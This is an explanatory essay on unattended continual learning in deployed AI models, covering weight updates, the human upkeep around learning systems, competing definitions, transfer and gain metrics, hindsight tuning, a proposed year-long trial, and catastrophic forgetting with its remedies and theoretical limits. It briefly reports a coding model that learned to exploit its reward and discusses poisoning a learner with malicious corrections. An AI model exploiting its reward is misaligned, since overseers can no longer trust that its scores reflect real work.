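# Unattended continual learning in deployed AI systems: what would count as solving it and why it remains open

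## What does it mean for a deployed AI system to keep learning unattended?

Continual learning is learning that continues from a stream of new experience instead of ending after one period of training. Most AI models in public use do not learn this way. A company trains a model and releases it, and the numbers inside the model then stay fixed, however many conversations it takes part in. To improve the model, the company trains again and releases a new version. With unattended continual learning, a released model would keep changing its own numbers for months or years, with nobody choosing its training material, repairing the score it trains on or checking each change before it reaches users.

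### From training to release

These numbers are the model's weights. Today's language models are neural networks, programs that pass information through layers of simple connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, defines a weight as the strength of one connection. A large model has billions of weights. When text comes in, the network combines it with the weights and produces a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next.

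Training adjusts the weights so that those probabilities improve. The first and largest stage, pre-training, uses an enormous body of text, and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, writes out the quantity that it drives down, the loss:

L(θ) = − Σ log p(next token | the tokens before it; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights together, and the sum runs over every position in the training text. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the tokens that did in fact come next. In a gradient step, the computer measures the loss on a batch of text, works out for each weight which direction of change would lower it, and nudges all the weights that way at once. In its simplest form:

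θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

The gradient, ∇L, lists one slope per weight. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the nudge, and somebody has to pick it. If η is too large, the step damages what the model could already do, and if it is too small, the model barely learns.

Later training mostly repeats this step with different material. Fine-tuning continues training a pre-trained model on a smaller set of examples, such as radiological images. Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of examples to copy. The model produces an answer, a reward function grades it, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The grade may come from a person's rating or from a program that runs the code the model wrote.

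Engineers can leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common kind of adapter, adds the product of two thin grids to a large grid of weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA adapter of width 8 for that grid holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Whatever the method, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment, so that they can restore an earlier version.

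The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and points out that the freezing step is easy to miss. Freezing matters because it means users get the same system the testers examined, until the next version.

Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. After pre-training, developers alternate between further training and testing until the model meets their specification. They keep updating models after release, often with more fine-tuning, but in separate rounds that someone decides to start.

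Continual learning research began with much the same picture. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies three assumptions behind the field's classical methods: learning happens in a dedicated stage before deployment, what the model learns is stored in its weights, and the updates are gradient steps on data that someone has supplied or collected. Researchers in this tradition train a network on one task after another and measure how much it forgets of the earlier ones. Forgetting is a real problem, but a model can do well on this test without learning anything after deployment.

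### One correction, four systems

Deployed models do adapt, in a sense, but using one word for several mechanisms causes much confusion. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues classify these mechanisms by where the new experience ends up, with a frozen system at the bottom and three levels of learning above it.

Suppose a software team has replaced the function `log_event` with `audit_write`. The team's coding assistant finished training before the change, so it suggests `log_event`. A programmer corrects it.

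If the system is frozen in the strict sense, the correction has no effect on later answers. The system handles each query independently, so the same question produces the same range of answers as before.

If the system learns within the conversation, the correction stays in the context window, the text that the model reads before each answer. The assistant writes `audit_write` for the rest of the session. When the programmer opens a new session the next morning, the assistant uses `log_event` again because the model's weights have not changed.

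A system that learns through stored notes writes a line to a file, such as "this team uses `audit_write`", and loads it into the context window in later sessions. Memory features in chatbots work this way, as do systems that look up documents before answering. The lesson outlasts the conversation, and anyone with access to the file can read the line or delete it.

In a system that learns by changing its weights, the correction becomes training material. After one or more gradient steps, the model gives `audit_write` a higher probability even without a note in its context. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical assistant of this kind, CodeBot, whose weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, so the model in month six differs from the one in month one and from the one that evaluators tested. The lesson is spread across the weights,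 so there is no single line to delete, and according to the essay, nobody knows how to remove it reliably. Restoring an earlier checkpoint would remove it, along with everything else the model had learned since.

Pacchiardi and colleagues note that stored notes and weight changes can be private to one user or shared by everyone on a central model. The difference matters because, if weight changes are shared, a second company that still uses `log_event` may start getting suggestions for a function it does not have.

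The same paper writes z for the system's internal state after everything it has been through and x for a new query, so the answer is a draw from the distribution p(· | z, x). In a frozen system z never changes, while in the others it does and may include the current conversation, a store of notes, the weights, or any combination of these. Continual learning in the narrow sense used here requires the weights to change.

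Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude weight changes from one-off fine-tuning ordered by a user and from new versions released by the developer, because neither involves the "continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience" that interests them. The meaning of "continuous" is fairly clear, but "autonomous" needs a more careful definition.

### The jobs people do

A model that learns in service today has people around it. Their work, or upkeep, comes to roughly seven jobs, which look like this for the coding assistant:

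| Job | What somebody does |
|---|---|
| Choose the data | Decides which of the day's corrections go into training, and throws out the mistaken ones and those that contain passwords |
| Define the reward | Decides whether a suggestion succeeds when the programmer accepts it, or only if the code is still there a week later, and changes the rule when it turns out badly |
| Set the learning rate and other settings | Picks how far each batch of corrections may move the weights |
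| Test | Checks that the updated model still writes sound code in other languages and still refuses to write malware |
| Approve | Lets the update reach users, or holds it back |
| Undo | Puts an earlier checkpoint back when complaints arrive |
| Decide when to stop | Ends a training run, or the whole experiment |

Engineers who run machine-learning products describe much the same work. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) reports that their tasks include cleaning and labelling data, releasing models in stages, retraining them, monitoring them live and maintaining fallback models. In the interviews for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), retraining schedules ran from hourly to every few months, and no engineer reported a scientific procedure for choosing one. One engineer's retraining runs took three to four hours, and each started as soon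 as the last had finished. Another said of constantly evaluating models, "This is people's jobs now". *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) cites interview evidence that practitioners routinely monitor their models, call in a colleague and revert bad releases. These accounts concern machine learning in general, and the details will differ for a large language model, but all seven jobs would probably remain.

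A system's autonomy therefore depends on how many of these jobs people still do. *AutoML to Date and Beyond* (Karmaker, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) ranks tools that automate machine learning on seven levels, from 0 to 6, by whether they perform each subtask. Many tools could train a model and tune its settings, but the paper lists no existing tool at level 6, where the tool would also formulate the problem and recommend what to do with the results. The scale covers building a model, and the paper mentions only in passing that maintenance and monitoring also fall to data scientists and engineers. It is still relevant here because the jobs that resisted automation were the ones that involve deciding what is wanted.

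For the same reason, counting the jobs a system does for itself can mislead. A system that picks its own learning rate but needs an engineer to repair its reward every week is still far from learning unattended. A single job can also be handed over by degrees. *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (2021) describes five levels: a person does the task; a person directs the tool; the system proposes and a person approves; the system acts and reports, and a person may step in at any time; the system acts with nobody in the loop. Claims of autonomy are hardest to check at the fourth level, because an assistant with an engineer on call looks the same as one without until something breaks, and we can distinguish them only from a record of what the engineer did.

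Work that people finish before the run starts does not make a system attended. Somebody has to write the first reward, settings and release test, and the run is unattended if only the system itself changes them after that. Ordinary use does not count as upkeep either. The programmer who objects to `log_event` is part of the world that the assistant learns from. But an engineer who removes that objection from the training batch is doing upkeep, and so is a contractor the company pays to grade answers every Friday, even if neither touches a weight.

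### Frequent updates and self-made updates

How often a model updates doesn't determine whether its learning is unattended. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, can ship a new checkpoint of its coding model as often as every five hours. Cursor's staff still watch the model's behaviour and have rewritten the reward when the model learned to exploit it. A model that changed its weights only once a quarter, with nobody monitoring it, would be far closer to unattended.

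Having the model make the change itself doesn't settle the question either. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, its graded answers on practice problems and a programming session, but blocked gradient steps. The model had to work out what was going wrong and write new values into its weights. Its best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 mathematics problems it had never seen. The model also did some of the upkeep. It tested its edits, and in five of the first eight sessions that included a final check, it withdrew them and left the model in use unchanged.

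This result is striking, but the system is still far from learning unattended. Fan and colleagues automated the changes to the model and part of the testing and approval, but they chose the 3,000 practice problems and the grading rule that defined the reward. They also capped each session at 20 runs of the model and built the final check on problems that the session could not read. Every session started from the original weights, so the edits did not accumulate as they would in a model that had been learning for a year.

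### Why people want it

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses a frozen version of CodeBot to make the case for continual learning. CodeBot was trained in January, so it has no information about libraries released in March. It cannot learn a team's conventions, and it repeats a mistake on the same code even after a hundred corrections. Companies are interested in continual learning too. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Cursor's model for particular organisations, whose coding habits differ from what is typical.

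Some of this learning doesn't require changing the model's weights. A note about `audit_write` would fix the problem in the running example, and a search tool can find the documentation for a new library. Changing the weights is most appealing when the lesson is hard to write down, such as a feel for how a large codebase fits together, or when the notes would become longer than the model can usefully read before each answer.

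Unattended learning would also lower the cost of updating a model by saving labour. Developers don't spend the hundreds of millions of dollars usually cited for retraining just to teach a model about one library. Continual fine-tuning already keeps large models current without repeating pre-training, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. The same report rates fine-tuning as only moderately compute-intensive but highly labour-intensive.

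A company can pay people to test and approve a few new versions of one model each year. But if each of ten thousand customer teams has its own weights, and those weights change daily, the company has ten thousand updates to test and approve every day. Pacchiardi and colleagues would ideally test a system after every step of learning, but they conclude that this is infeasible when adaptation is frequent and specific to each user. An assistant whose weights fit each team would therefore need something close to unattended learning.

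## What would count as solving it?

The several published definitions of continual learning differ on which systems qualify. None of the main ones includes upkeep, so a model could satisfy any of them even if engineers repaired it every week. A test of unattended learning can borrow much from these definitions, but it must also count the human work spent on upkeep.

### Definitions that disagree

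The most exact definition comes from Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They call a reinforcement learning problem continual if "the best agents never stop learning", where an agent is anything that chooses actions in light of its history. To pin down "stop", they start from a basis, which is a set of ways of behaving. For a neural network, the basis could be every possible setting of the weights. A learning rule picks a member of the basis after each new experience, as gradient descent does when it replaces one setting of the weights with another. The agent has stopped learning if, after some history h, one member b of the basis satisfies

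agent(h, h′) = b(h, h′) for every continuation h′ that could occur.

From then on the agent acts exactly as b would, whatever happens to it. A continual learning agent never reaches that point.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small world that has ten versions, each with its own rules and rewards. The version has a 0.1% chance of changing at every step, and the agent can't directly observe which one it is in. Over 250 runs, a learner that kept its learning rate at 0.1 earned more reward on average than one whose rate shrank to zero, a result Abel and colleagues call unsurprising.

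The definition has odd consequences for a deployed model. It depends on the basis, as Abel and colleagues acknowledge. If the basis is the set of possible weights, a frozen assistant that keeps notes isn't a continual learner, because its weights never change. If the basis is the set of fixed rules for answering a question without looking at any notes, the same assistant may count, since its answers keep changing as the notes grow. A model whose weights changed at random and never settled would also count, even though it would be a terrible assistant. The definition is also impossible to confirm by observation, because no one can watch a system long enough to see that it never stops changing.

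*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), by researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere, defines continual learning by its results, as "increasing competence as the world changes". It accepts any method, including edits to a prompt or a memory, so the frozen assistant with good notes can meet the definition, while the random wanderer fails it. The paper distinguishes several kinds of change: a new subject, slow drift in a familiar task, a particular fact becoming false, and the effects of the model's own earlier actions on what it faces next.

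A looser definition used in discussions of AI agents treats continual learning as a matter of degree. A system is a good continual learner if it keeps making lasting changes while in use, gains useful knowledge from them without needing huge amounts of experience, and doesn't badly damage its existing skills. Notes also count as lasting changes under this definition.

Three versions of the coding assistant show how far the definitions come apart. The second column takes the possible weights as the basis.

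| System | Never settles on fixed weights | Grows more competent as the world changes | Lasting, efficient updates without serious forgetting | Needs no upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model that writes its own notes | Fails | Can pass | Can pass | Can pass |
| Model that staff retrain every few hours, filtering the data and repairing the reward | Passes | Can pass | Can pass | Fails |
| Model that changes its own weights and slowly gets worse | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |

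Unattended continual learning, in the sense used here, requires a system that passes in every column.

Two recent papers come closer to the last column. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) compares two ways of running a system whose performance decays. In one, human experts retrain the system whenever its performance falls below a threshold they have set, and the decline then begins again. In the other, the learner decides when and how to update itself. Behdin and colleagues grant that scheduled retraining is a legitimate form of learning, but they object that it ties the timing and direction of each update to what people happen to know.

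That is nearly the distinction between attended and unattended learning, but they limit their argument to deployments in which a reward signal "exists and can be trusted". Keeping a reward trustworthy is one of the harder parts of upkeep, and they assume it is already done. They also recommend live monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner misbehaves, but they don't specify whether a person or a program should switch to it.

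Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, list ten properties that a long-lived learning agent should have, from stable memory to planning. Their first condition is that the agent be tested over one uninterrupted life, learning throughout, with nobody resetting its world or telling it when a new task has begun. They also rule out configuring the agent with information from its complete life. They know of no published evaluation in which one agent shows all ten properties together. The list doesn't include a count of interventions, so an agent could show all ten while an engineer removed bad data every evening.

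### Scoring what a model keeps and gains

Researchers who train a model on a series of tasks usually report two averages. Backward transfer measures how later training changed the model's performance on earlier tasks. Forward transfer measures how much earlier training helped with tasks the model had not yet trained on.

Suppose the coding assistant learns a logging library, then a database and then a testing tool. After each stage, the experimenters test it on the tasks and record the percentage of answers it gets right. These are the scores that matter:

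| When tested | Logging | Database | Testing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | – | 40 | 50 |
| After logging | 80 | 44 | – |
| After the database | – | 70 | 52 |
| After the testing tool | 65 | 68 | 75 |

For backward transfer, take each task's final score and subtract its score just after the model learned it. The testing tool drops out, since nothing came after it:

backward transfer = [(65 − 80) + (68 − 70)] / 2 = −8.5

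The negative number means that the model forgot. For forward transfer, take the score just before a task's own training and subtract the score of the untrained model. Logging drops out here, since nothing came before it:

forward transfer = [(44 − 40) + (52 − 50)] / 2 = +3

Learning the logging library made the assistant slightly better at the database before it had studied the database, which is an example of forward transfer. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* gives both formulas and treats forward transfer as the more telling measure, because a model can't get it just by fitting what it is currently studying.

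Both averages can mislead. A frozen model scores zero on backward transfer, which looks like perfect memory. An average of −8.5 could also come from one skill falling 17 points while another stayed the same. If the skill that fell was refusing to write malware, the average would hide the most important change.

Backward transfer also assumes that the old answers are still right. Once the team has replaced `log_event` with `audit_write`, the assistant ought to stop suggesting `log_event`, yet this would count as forgetting on an old test. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* handles this by sorting facts from monthly copies of Wikipedia into those that changed between copies and those that stayed the same throughout. A good learner should revise the changed facts and keep the stable ones. The paper calls a failure to revise "catastrophic memorizing", the opposite of catastrophic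 forgetting.

Neither kind of transfer answers a simpler question, which is whether the system does better than it would have done with no experience at all. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measure this with gain:

gain = reward with accumulated experience − reward of the same system without it

In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction of those queries left unused. Suppose that by question 18 the agent needs only 3 queries, for a reward of 0.8, while a copy that has seen none of the earlier questions needs 12, for a reward of 0.2. The gain is the difference, 0.6. An agent that needed 3 queries with or without experience would also earn a reward of 0.8, but its gain would be zero.

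To compare different tasks, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the largest possible gain, which is the maximum reward minus what the copy earned. If the maximum were 1 and the figures above were averages, the agent would have achieved 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%, of the possible gain.

Halfway through the task, a migration renames the tables. An agent that keeps relying on what it learned before the change may need more queries than the fresh copy, which makes its gain negative. For a system that learns by changing its weights, the fresh copy is the original checkpoint. But gain includes the effects of everything that has happened since that checkpoint. If an engineer deleted a hundred mistaken corrections in that time, the benefit of that work is counted as learning.

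### Settings chosen with hindsight

Preparation before a run doesn't count as upkeep. This leaves a loophole, because experimenters can use a simulation to find out in advance how the run will go.

Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2025) named this practice "lifetime tuning" in *Position: Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*. In a typical experiment with Atari video games, the designers try each candidate group of settings for 200 million frames, choose the best group and then report its results over 200 million frames. They therefore choose settings such as the learning rate after seeing how each group performs over the full run. An operator of a real assistant could do this only by repeating the same year with each group of settings. When Mesbahi and colleagues tuned this way, ordinary algorithms did as well as those designed for continual learning,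 but the specialised algorithms did better when tuning was limited to a fraction of the run.

The restricted procedure has one number to choose, k. The designers may try out settings on the first k percent of a run's steps. They then fix the settings and start the full run. *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, 2024) describes the experiments in detail. Most used the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that estimates how much reward each possible action will bring. The robot experiment used soft actor-critic, an algorithm suited to continuous movement. The comparison agents had either settings tuned on the whole run or standard settings from earlier research.

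| Task | Full run | Tuning allowed on | What changes during the run | Result of early tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch falling objects | 10 million steps | 100,000 steps | Two parts of the agent's view swap places every 10,000 steps | Performance collapses after the tuning window |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 10 million steps | 100,000 steps | Nothing | Performance collapses after the tuning window |
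| Move a simulated four-legged robot | 1 million steps | 10,000 steps of training, after 10,000 of random movement | Walking gives way to running halfway through | Better early walking, then almost no learning of running |
| Collect items in an endless grid | 1.5 million steps | 300,000 steps | Some items switch between good and bad every 150,000 steps | Better at first, worse over the whole run |

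The pole-balancing task is the most instructive case because its environment never changes, so the settings alone must have caused the collapse. A short tuning window favours settings that make the agent learn fastest, and Mesbahi found that it tended to select higher learning rates and less exploration. In the catching game, tuning on 1% of the run picked a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate picked by tuning on the whole run. Mesbahi also tried windows of 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 70 and 100%, and performance generally improved as the designer saw more of the run in advance.

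Some known remedies help, but none helps everywhere. In the 2024 version of the lifetime-tuning paper, layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, kept performance steady in the pole task but did worse than the other remedies in the grid. A penalty for moving the weights far from their starting values worked best in the grid but made the robot perform worse. Someone would therefore still have to choose the right remedy before knowing what the system would encounter in deployment.

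These experiments were small. The DQN agents for catching and balancing had two layers of 32 units, and the main comparisons averaged about ten runs per condition. The results don't show that a large language model would collapse in the same way, but they do show that a good result from a fully tuned run is weak evidence about a run that nobody can try out beforehand. The problem also affects models that don't play games. *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (2024) reports more than 8,000 experiments on models that learn new categories over time. When settings were chosen on one sequence of tasks and tested on another, most of the leading methods failed to match their published results.

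### A proposed trial

None of these papers sets out a single test that covers everything. The trial described here combines their parts in a new way, and its thresholds are judgement calls. It tests the coding assistant for at least a year.

The developers first hand over the starting weights, the reward, the learning rate, the rules for selecting data, the release test and the procedure for undoing updates. They may tune all of these on the first four days of the year, about 1% of it. After that, only the system may change them, which prevents the developers from tuning them over the system's whole lifetime. The developers also declare limits on storage and computing. Without limits, as Meinert and colleagues point out, a system can look stable by replaying everything it has ever seen or by keeping a separate model for every task, and its storage and computing needs then grow without end.

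The assistant learns from the real requests of working programmers, in the order they arrive. Nobody labels the tasks, announces that a library has changed, or resets the assistant's environment to an earlier state. These conditions rule out systems that can handle only the changes their designers anticipated.

Every human intervention is logged with its time, its purpose, the minutes it took and what it changed. Programmers' everyday corrections are not logged, since they are ordinary use. Changes of goal are harder to classify. Behdin and colleagues list them among the reasons deployed systems need to keep learning, and note that designers or other stakeholders often impose them. If a company bans a software licence and its programmers tell the assistant, the assistant should learn the rule from them. If an engineer rewrites the reward to enforce the ban, that is logged as an intervention,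 perhaps under its own label so that readers can distinguish new goals from repairs. Staff can stop the system at any time, but doing so ends the unattended period.

The learner then needs rivals. Replaying one stream of requests to all of them won't work, because an assistant's suggestions change the code that its users write and therefore what they ask next. The organisers should instead assign programming teams at random to the learner or to one of three alternatives:

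- **The frozen original.** If the learner can't beat it, a year of weight changes achieved nothing. It also exposes a year in which the work simply became easier.
- **A frozen model with notes.** If this does just as well, the benefit came from remembering things, and changing the weights was unnecessary.
- **A model that people retrain on a schedule.** This is the normal alternative, and the difference between it and the learner is the price of doing without people. Its staff keep a log too, so that the comparison includes their hours.

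Outside testers take five measurements. Where they can, they test copies of the current checkpoint so that the deployed system doesn't learn from the test questions. They keep the results from the developers unless they find something dangerous enough to stop the trial.

| Measurement | How the testers take it | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| New learning | Gain over the frozen original on libraries and conventions that appeared during the year | A system that stays safe by barely changing |
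| Retention | Weekly tests of old skills and of facts that are still true, with outdated facts scored separately | A system that pays for new knowledge with old |
| Safety behaviour | Weekly tests of honesty and of refusals, such as refusing to write malware | A system that becomes more useful and less safe |
| Resistance to hostile input | Testers pose as users and submit false or malicious corrections on dates the developers don't know | A system that depends on every user being honest |
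| Recovery | Testers corrupt one update, then time the repair and check how much good learning survives it | A system that has merely been lucky so far |

The tests are weekly because a model's old skills can decline sharply while it adjusts to something new and then recover, which Meinert and colleagues call the stability gap. A single test at the end of the year would miss these temporary losses, even though users would notice them. The tests for hostile input and recovery have to run inside the live learning system, because a copy that isn't learning has no learning process to poison or repair. For those two tests, the organisers would need consenting teams and a deployment where a faulty suggestion does little harm.

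### Why time and interventions matter more than the final score

Suppose one assistant finishes the year with a score of 82 after engineers intervened 20 times a month, and another finishes with 78 after six months without any intervention. The second score is much better evidence of unattended learning, because engineers could have produced the 82 by restoring a good checkpoint the week before the test. A customer might well prefer the first assistant anyway.

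In the tuning experiments, agents tuned on only a small early part of a run could learn faster at first than agents tuned on the whole run, but they then deteriorated. An evaluation that ended with the tuning period could therefore have favored agents that were about to fail.

Waiting longer before judging a system also gives stronger statistical evidence. If a system needs an average of r interventions a month, and they occur independently, the chance that it needs none in m months is e^(−rm). That chance is above about 5% when r is below about 3/m, so m months without an intervention can't rule out rates that low. After one month without an intervention, the true rate could still be as high as three a month. After twelve, it is probably no higher than one every four months.

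Running a hundred copies for one month would lower the estimate further, to about one intervention every 33 months. But that figure assumes the intervention rate is the same in month twelve as in month one. That may not hold for a model whose weights keep changing, and a hundred one-month runs can't reveal a fault that takes ten months to develop.

A company can keep its intervention log empty by ignoring complaints, so the log has to be read alongside the weekly measurements. The best single result to report would be the longest period in which nobody intervened and all five measurements stayed within limits fixed in advance. For the rest of the year, the organisers would report interventions per month and the hours they took, to distinguish a system that needs ten minutes of help each quarter from one that needs a full-time team.

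## Why do neural networks lose old skills, and sometimes the ability to learn?

A gradient step lowers the loss on the current batch of data, regardless of the effect on the model's other abilities. This causes most of the problems that arise when a model keeps training, and a model with only two weights is enough to show it.

### Forgetting in a model with two weights

The model takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and outputs

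w1·x1 + w2·x2

Both weights start at 1. Task A has one example, the input (1, 1) with the target 2. The model already gets this right, because 1 + 1 = 2. Task B also has one example, the input (1, 0) with the target 3. The model outputs 1, so it needs training.

Training on B alone raises w1 to 3. The other weight, w2, stays at 1 because x2 is zero in B's example, so w2 has no effect on the output. B's output is now correct, but A's has risen to 4, twice its target.

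The model could have fit both tasks, since the weights (3, −1) output 3 on B and 3 − 1 = 2 on A. But reaching those weights requires lowering w2, and only A's gradient can do that. Suppose we train on both examples together, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.5. The first step takes the weights to (2, 1). A's output is now 3, which is too high, so A's gradient starts lowering w2. The next two steps reach (2, 0.5) and (2.25, 0.25), and the weights eventually settle at (3, −1).

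Large networks forget for the same reason, except that many skills share billions of weights. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989 as "catastrophic interference", and by the time Robert French reviewed it in 1999 the usual name was catastrophic forgetting. The standard remedy has long been to train on a mix of old and new data. A company can do this when it retrains a model from its own archive, but a coding assistant that learns while deployed can revisit earlier requests only if the system stored them.

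### Protecting the weights that matter

If the old data has gone, a system can still keep a record of which weights the old task depended on. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, turned this idea into elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

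L_B is the loss on task B, and θ*_A,i is the value of weight i after training on task A. F_i estimates how much performance on A depends on that weight. It is the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, which near a minimum measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change. λ sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight toward its old value, with stiffer springs for the weights that matter more to A.

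Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each of which scrambled the pixels in its own fixed way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Holding every weight equally close to its old value protected those tasks but left too little freedom to learn new ones. With EWC, the network remembered the old tasks and learned the new ones. They also trained agents on ten Atari games in random order, using a scale on which human-level play on all ten would total 10. The ordinary agent never scored above 1. The EWC agent learned several games but scored lower than ten agents trained separately. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) published a replication under the original title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and confirmed on handwritten digits that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning.

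The two-weight model shows where the method falls short. A's output responds equally to both weights, so F_1 and F_2 are both 1. If λ is also 1, training minimises

½(w1 − 3)² + ½(w1 − 1)² + ½(w2 − 1)²

The minimum is at (2, 1), where the model outputs 3 on A and 2 on B. It is wrong by 1 on both tasks. Choosing a different λ doesn't help much, because A's error is 2/(1 + λ) and B's is 2λ/(1 + λ), which always add up to 2.

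Researchers call this the trade-off between stability (keeping what the model knows) and plasticity (being able to learn). The model learns B perfectly and forgets A when λ is zero, and it barely changes when λ is very large.

In this example, though, the trade-off comes from the penalty, not the tasks, since (3, −1) solves both. A penalty on the sum of the weights, ½(w1 + w2 − 2)², would be zero at that solution. It doesn't change when w1 rises and w2 falls by the same amount. EWC can't represent this penalty because it keeps one importance value per weight, while task A depends on a combination of weights. The full Fisher matrix contains the combination, but for a model with a billion weights it would have 10^18 entries.

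Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a related weakness in their game-playing agents. When they added noise to the weights only in directions they had estimated to be harmless, the agents' scores still fell. They concluded that the method underestimated the importance of some weights.

EWC also still needs some human upkeep. The agent could nearly do without people telling it which game it was playing, because a program inferred the game, and supplying the true label instead helped only modestly. But the researchers chose λ by searching over possible values, so the problem of tuning with hindsight remains.

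### What theory rules out

The two tasks can also be drawn as lines on a plane with axes w1 and w2. Any weights on the line w1 + w2 = 2 solve task A, and any on the line w1 = 3 solve task B. The lines cross at (3, −1), so only those weights solve both. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) generalise this picture in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*. Each task has a set of acceptable weights, and a learner that never forgets must keep its weights in the overlap of all the sets so far.

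The small model illustrates their result about memory. After task A, a learner that remembers only its current weights, (1, 1), has lost the other solutions on the line. Task B required w1 = 3, but another task could have required w1 = 7, making (7, −5) the right answer. To be sure of handling any later task, the learner has to retain every solution that is still acceptable, or at least one from each group of solutions that satisfy exactly the same tasks. Knoblauch and colleagues call this perfect memory. Their proof assumes, among other conditions, that for each of those groups, some sequence of tasks could rule out all the others.

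Remembering a task perfectly sometimes takes little storage. For task A, the equation w1 + w2 = 2 is enough. For a large network, though, the set of weights that still work for the old tasks may have no description much shorter than the data itself. This helps explain why methods that store old examples have tended to reduce forgetting more than methods that only limit changes to the weights.

The result about computation concerns finding a point in the overlap between two sets, which is at least as hard as deciding whether they overlap at all. If the sets can have shapes that make this decision NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a practical time, then learning without forgetting is NP-hard too.

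Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, ask how much memory a learner must carry from one task to the next. Their learner can draw as many examples as it likes from the current task, and a single rule fits all the tasks, so they never contradict one another. Even so, there are families of rules for which the memory must grow at least in proportion to

k · d · b / ε

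where k is the number of tasks, d measures how rich the family of rules is, b is the number of bits in one example and ε is the permitted error rate. Twice as many tasks need twice as much memory, which is no better than keeping a separate model for each. The proof builds early tasks that contain many details, then a final task and test question that make just one of them matter. Since the learner can't know which one in advance, it has to carry nearly all of them.

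A learner can need much less memory if it goes through the tasks more than once. Suppose the two-weight model alternates between its tasks, training fully on each. It goes from (3, 1) to (2, 0) on A, to (3, 0) on B, to (2.5, −0.5) on A and to (3, −0.5) on B. Its error on A, measured after each time it trains on B, halves from 2 to 1 to 0.5. The model approaches (3, −1) while storing only its two weights. Chen and colleagues prove a much more general result with a different algorithm. With c passes over the tasks, the required memory falls to roughly (k/ε)^(2/c) · d · b, ignoring slower-growing factors. For 1,000 tasks and a 1% error rate, about 46 passes bring the required memory close to what a single task needs.

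These are worst-case results, so they don't settle what will happen to a coding assistant. Chen and colleagues constructed their family of rules to be difficult, and the learner that Knoblauch and colleagues analyse has to succeed on every earlier task in any permitted sequence. Programmers don't choose their requests to exploit gaps in a model's memory. Much of their work recurs from week to week, so the assistant gets repeated passes without anyone arranging them, and related languages and libraries share structure that one set of weights can reuse. The assistant can also safely forget some things, such as a function that no longer exists.

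Memory that grows with the number of tasks may also be practical. Storing ten thousand 1,000-byte corrections a day would take less than 4 gigabytes a year, although replaying them all would take more and more computing. Chen and colleagues point out that deep networks went on to handle learning problems that similar theory had suggested were intractable, and handled them well.

The theorems rule out a fixed-memory method that is guaranteed to work on every possible stream of tasks. Any method that succeeds in practice depends on some regularity in its data. If that regularity ends months into an unattended run, the method can fail without anyone there to notice.

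### Hidden knowledge and erased knowledge

A drop in a model's test score doesn't prove that it has lost the knowledge being tested. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) distinguished lower scores from lost knowledge by using invented people, which let them control exactly what a model knew. They trained a language model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, such as where someone was born, and then trained it on 20,000 new people.

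Accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. It seemed unlikely that so few steps could have erased 100,000 biographies. Zheng and colleagues therefore took checkpoints from during and after the final stage, retrained each one for one pass on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. A model that had lost the facts would have failed, because the retraining didn't include the answers to the test questions. But accuracy returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for those from the end of training.

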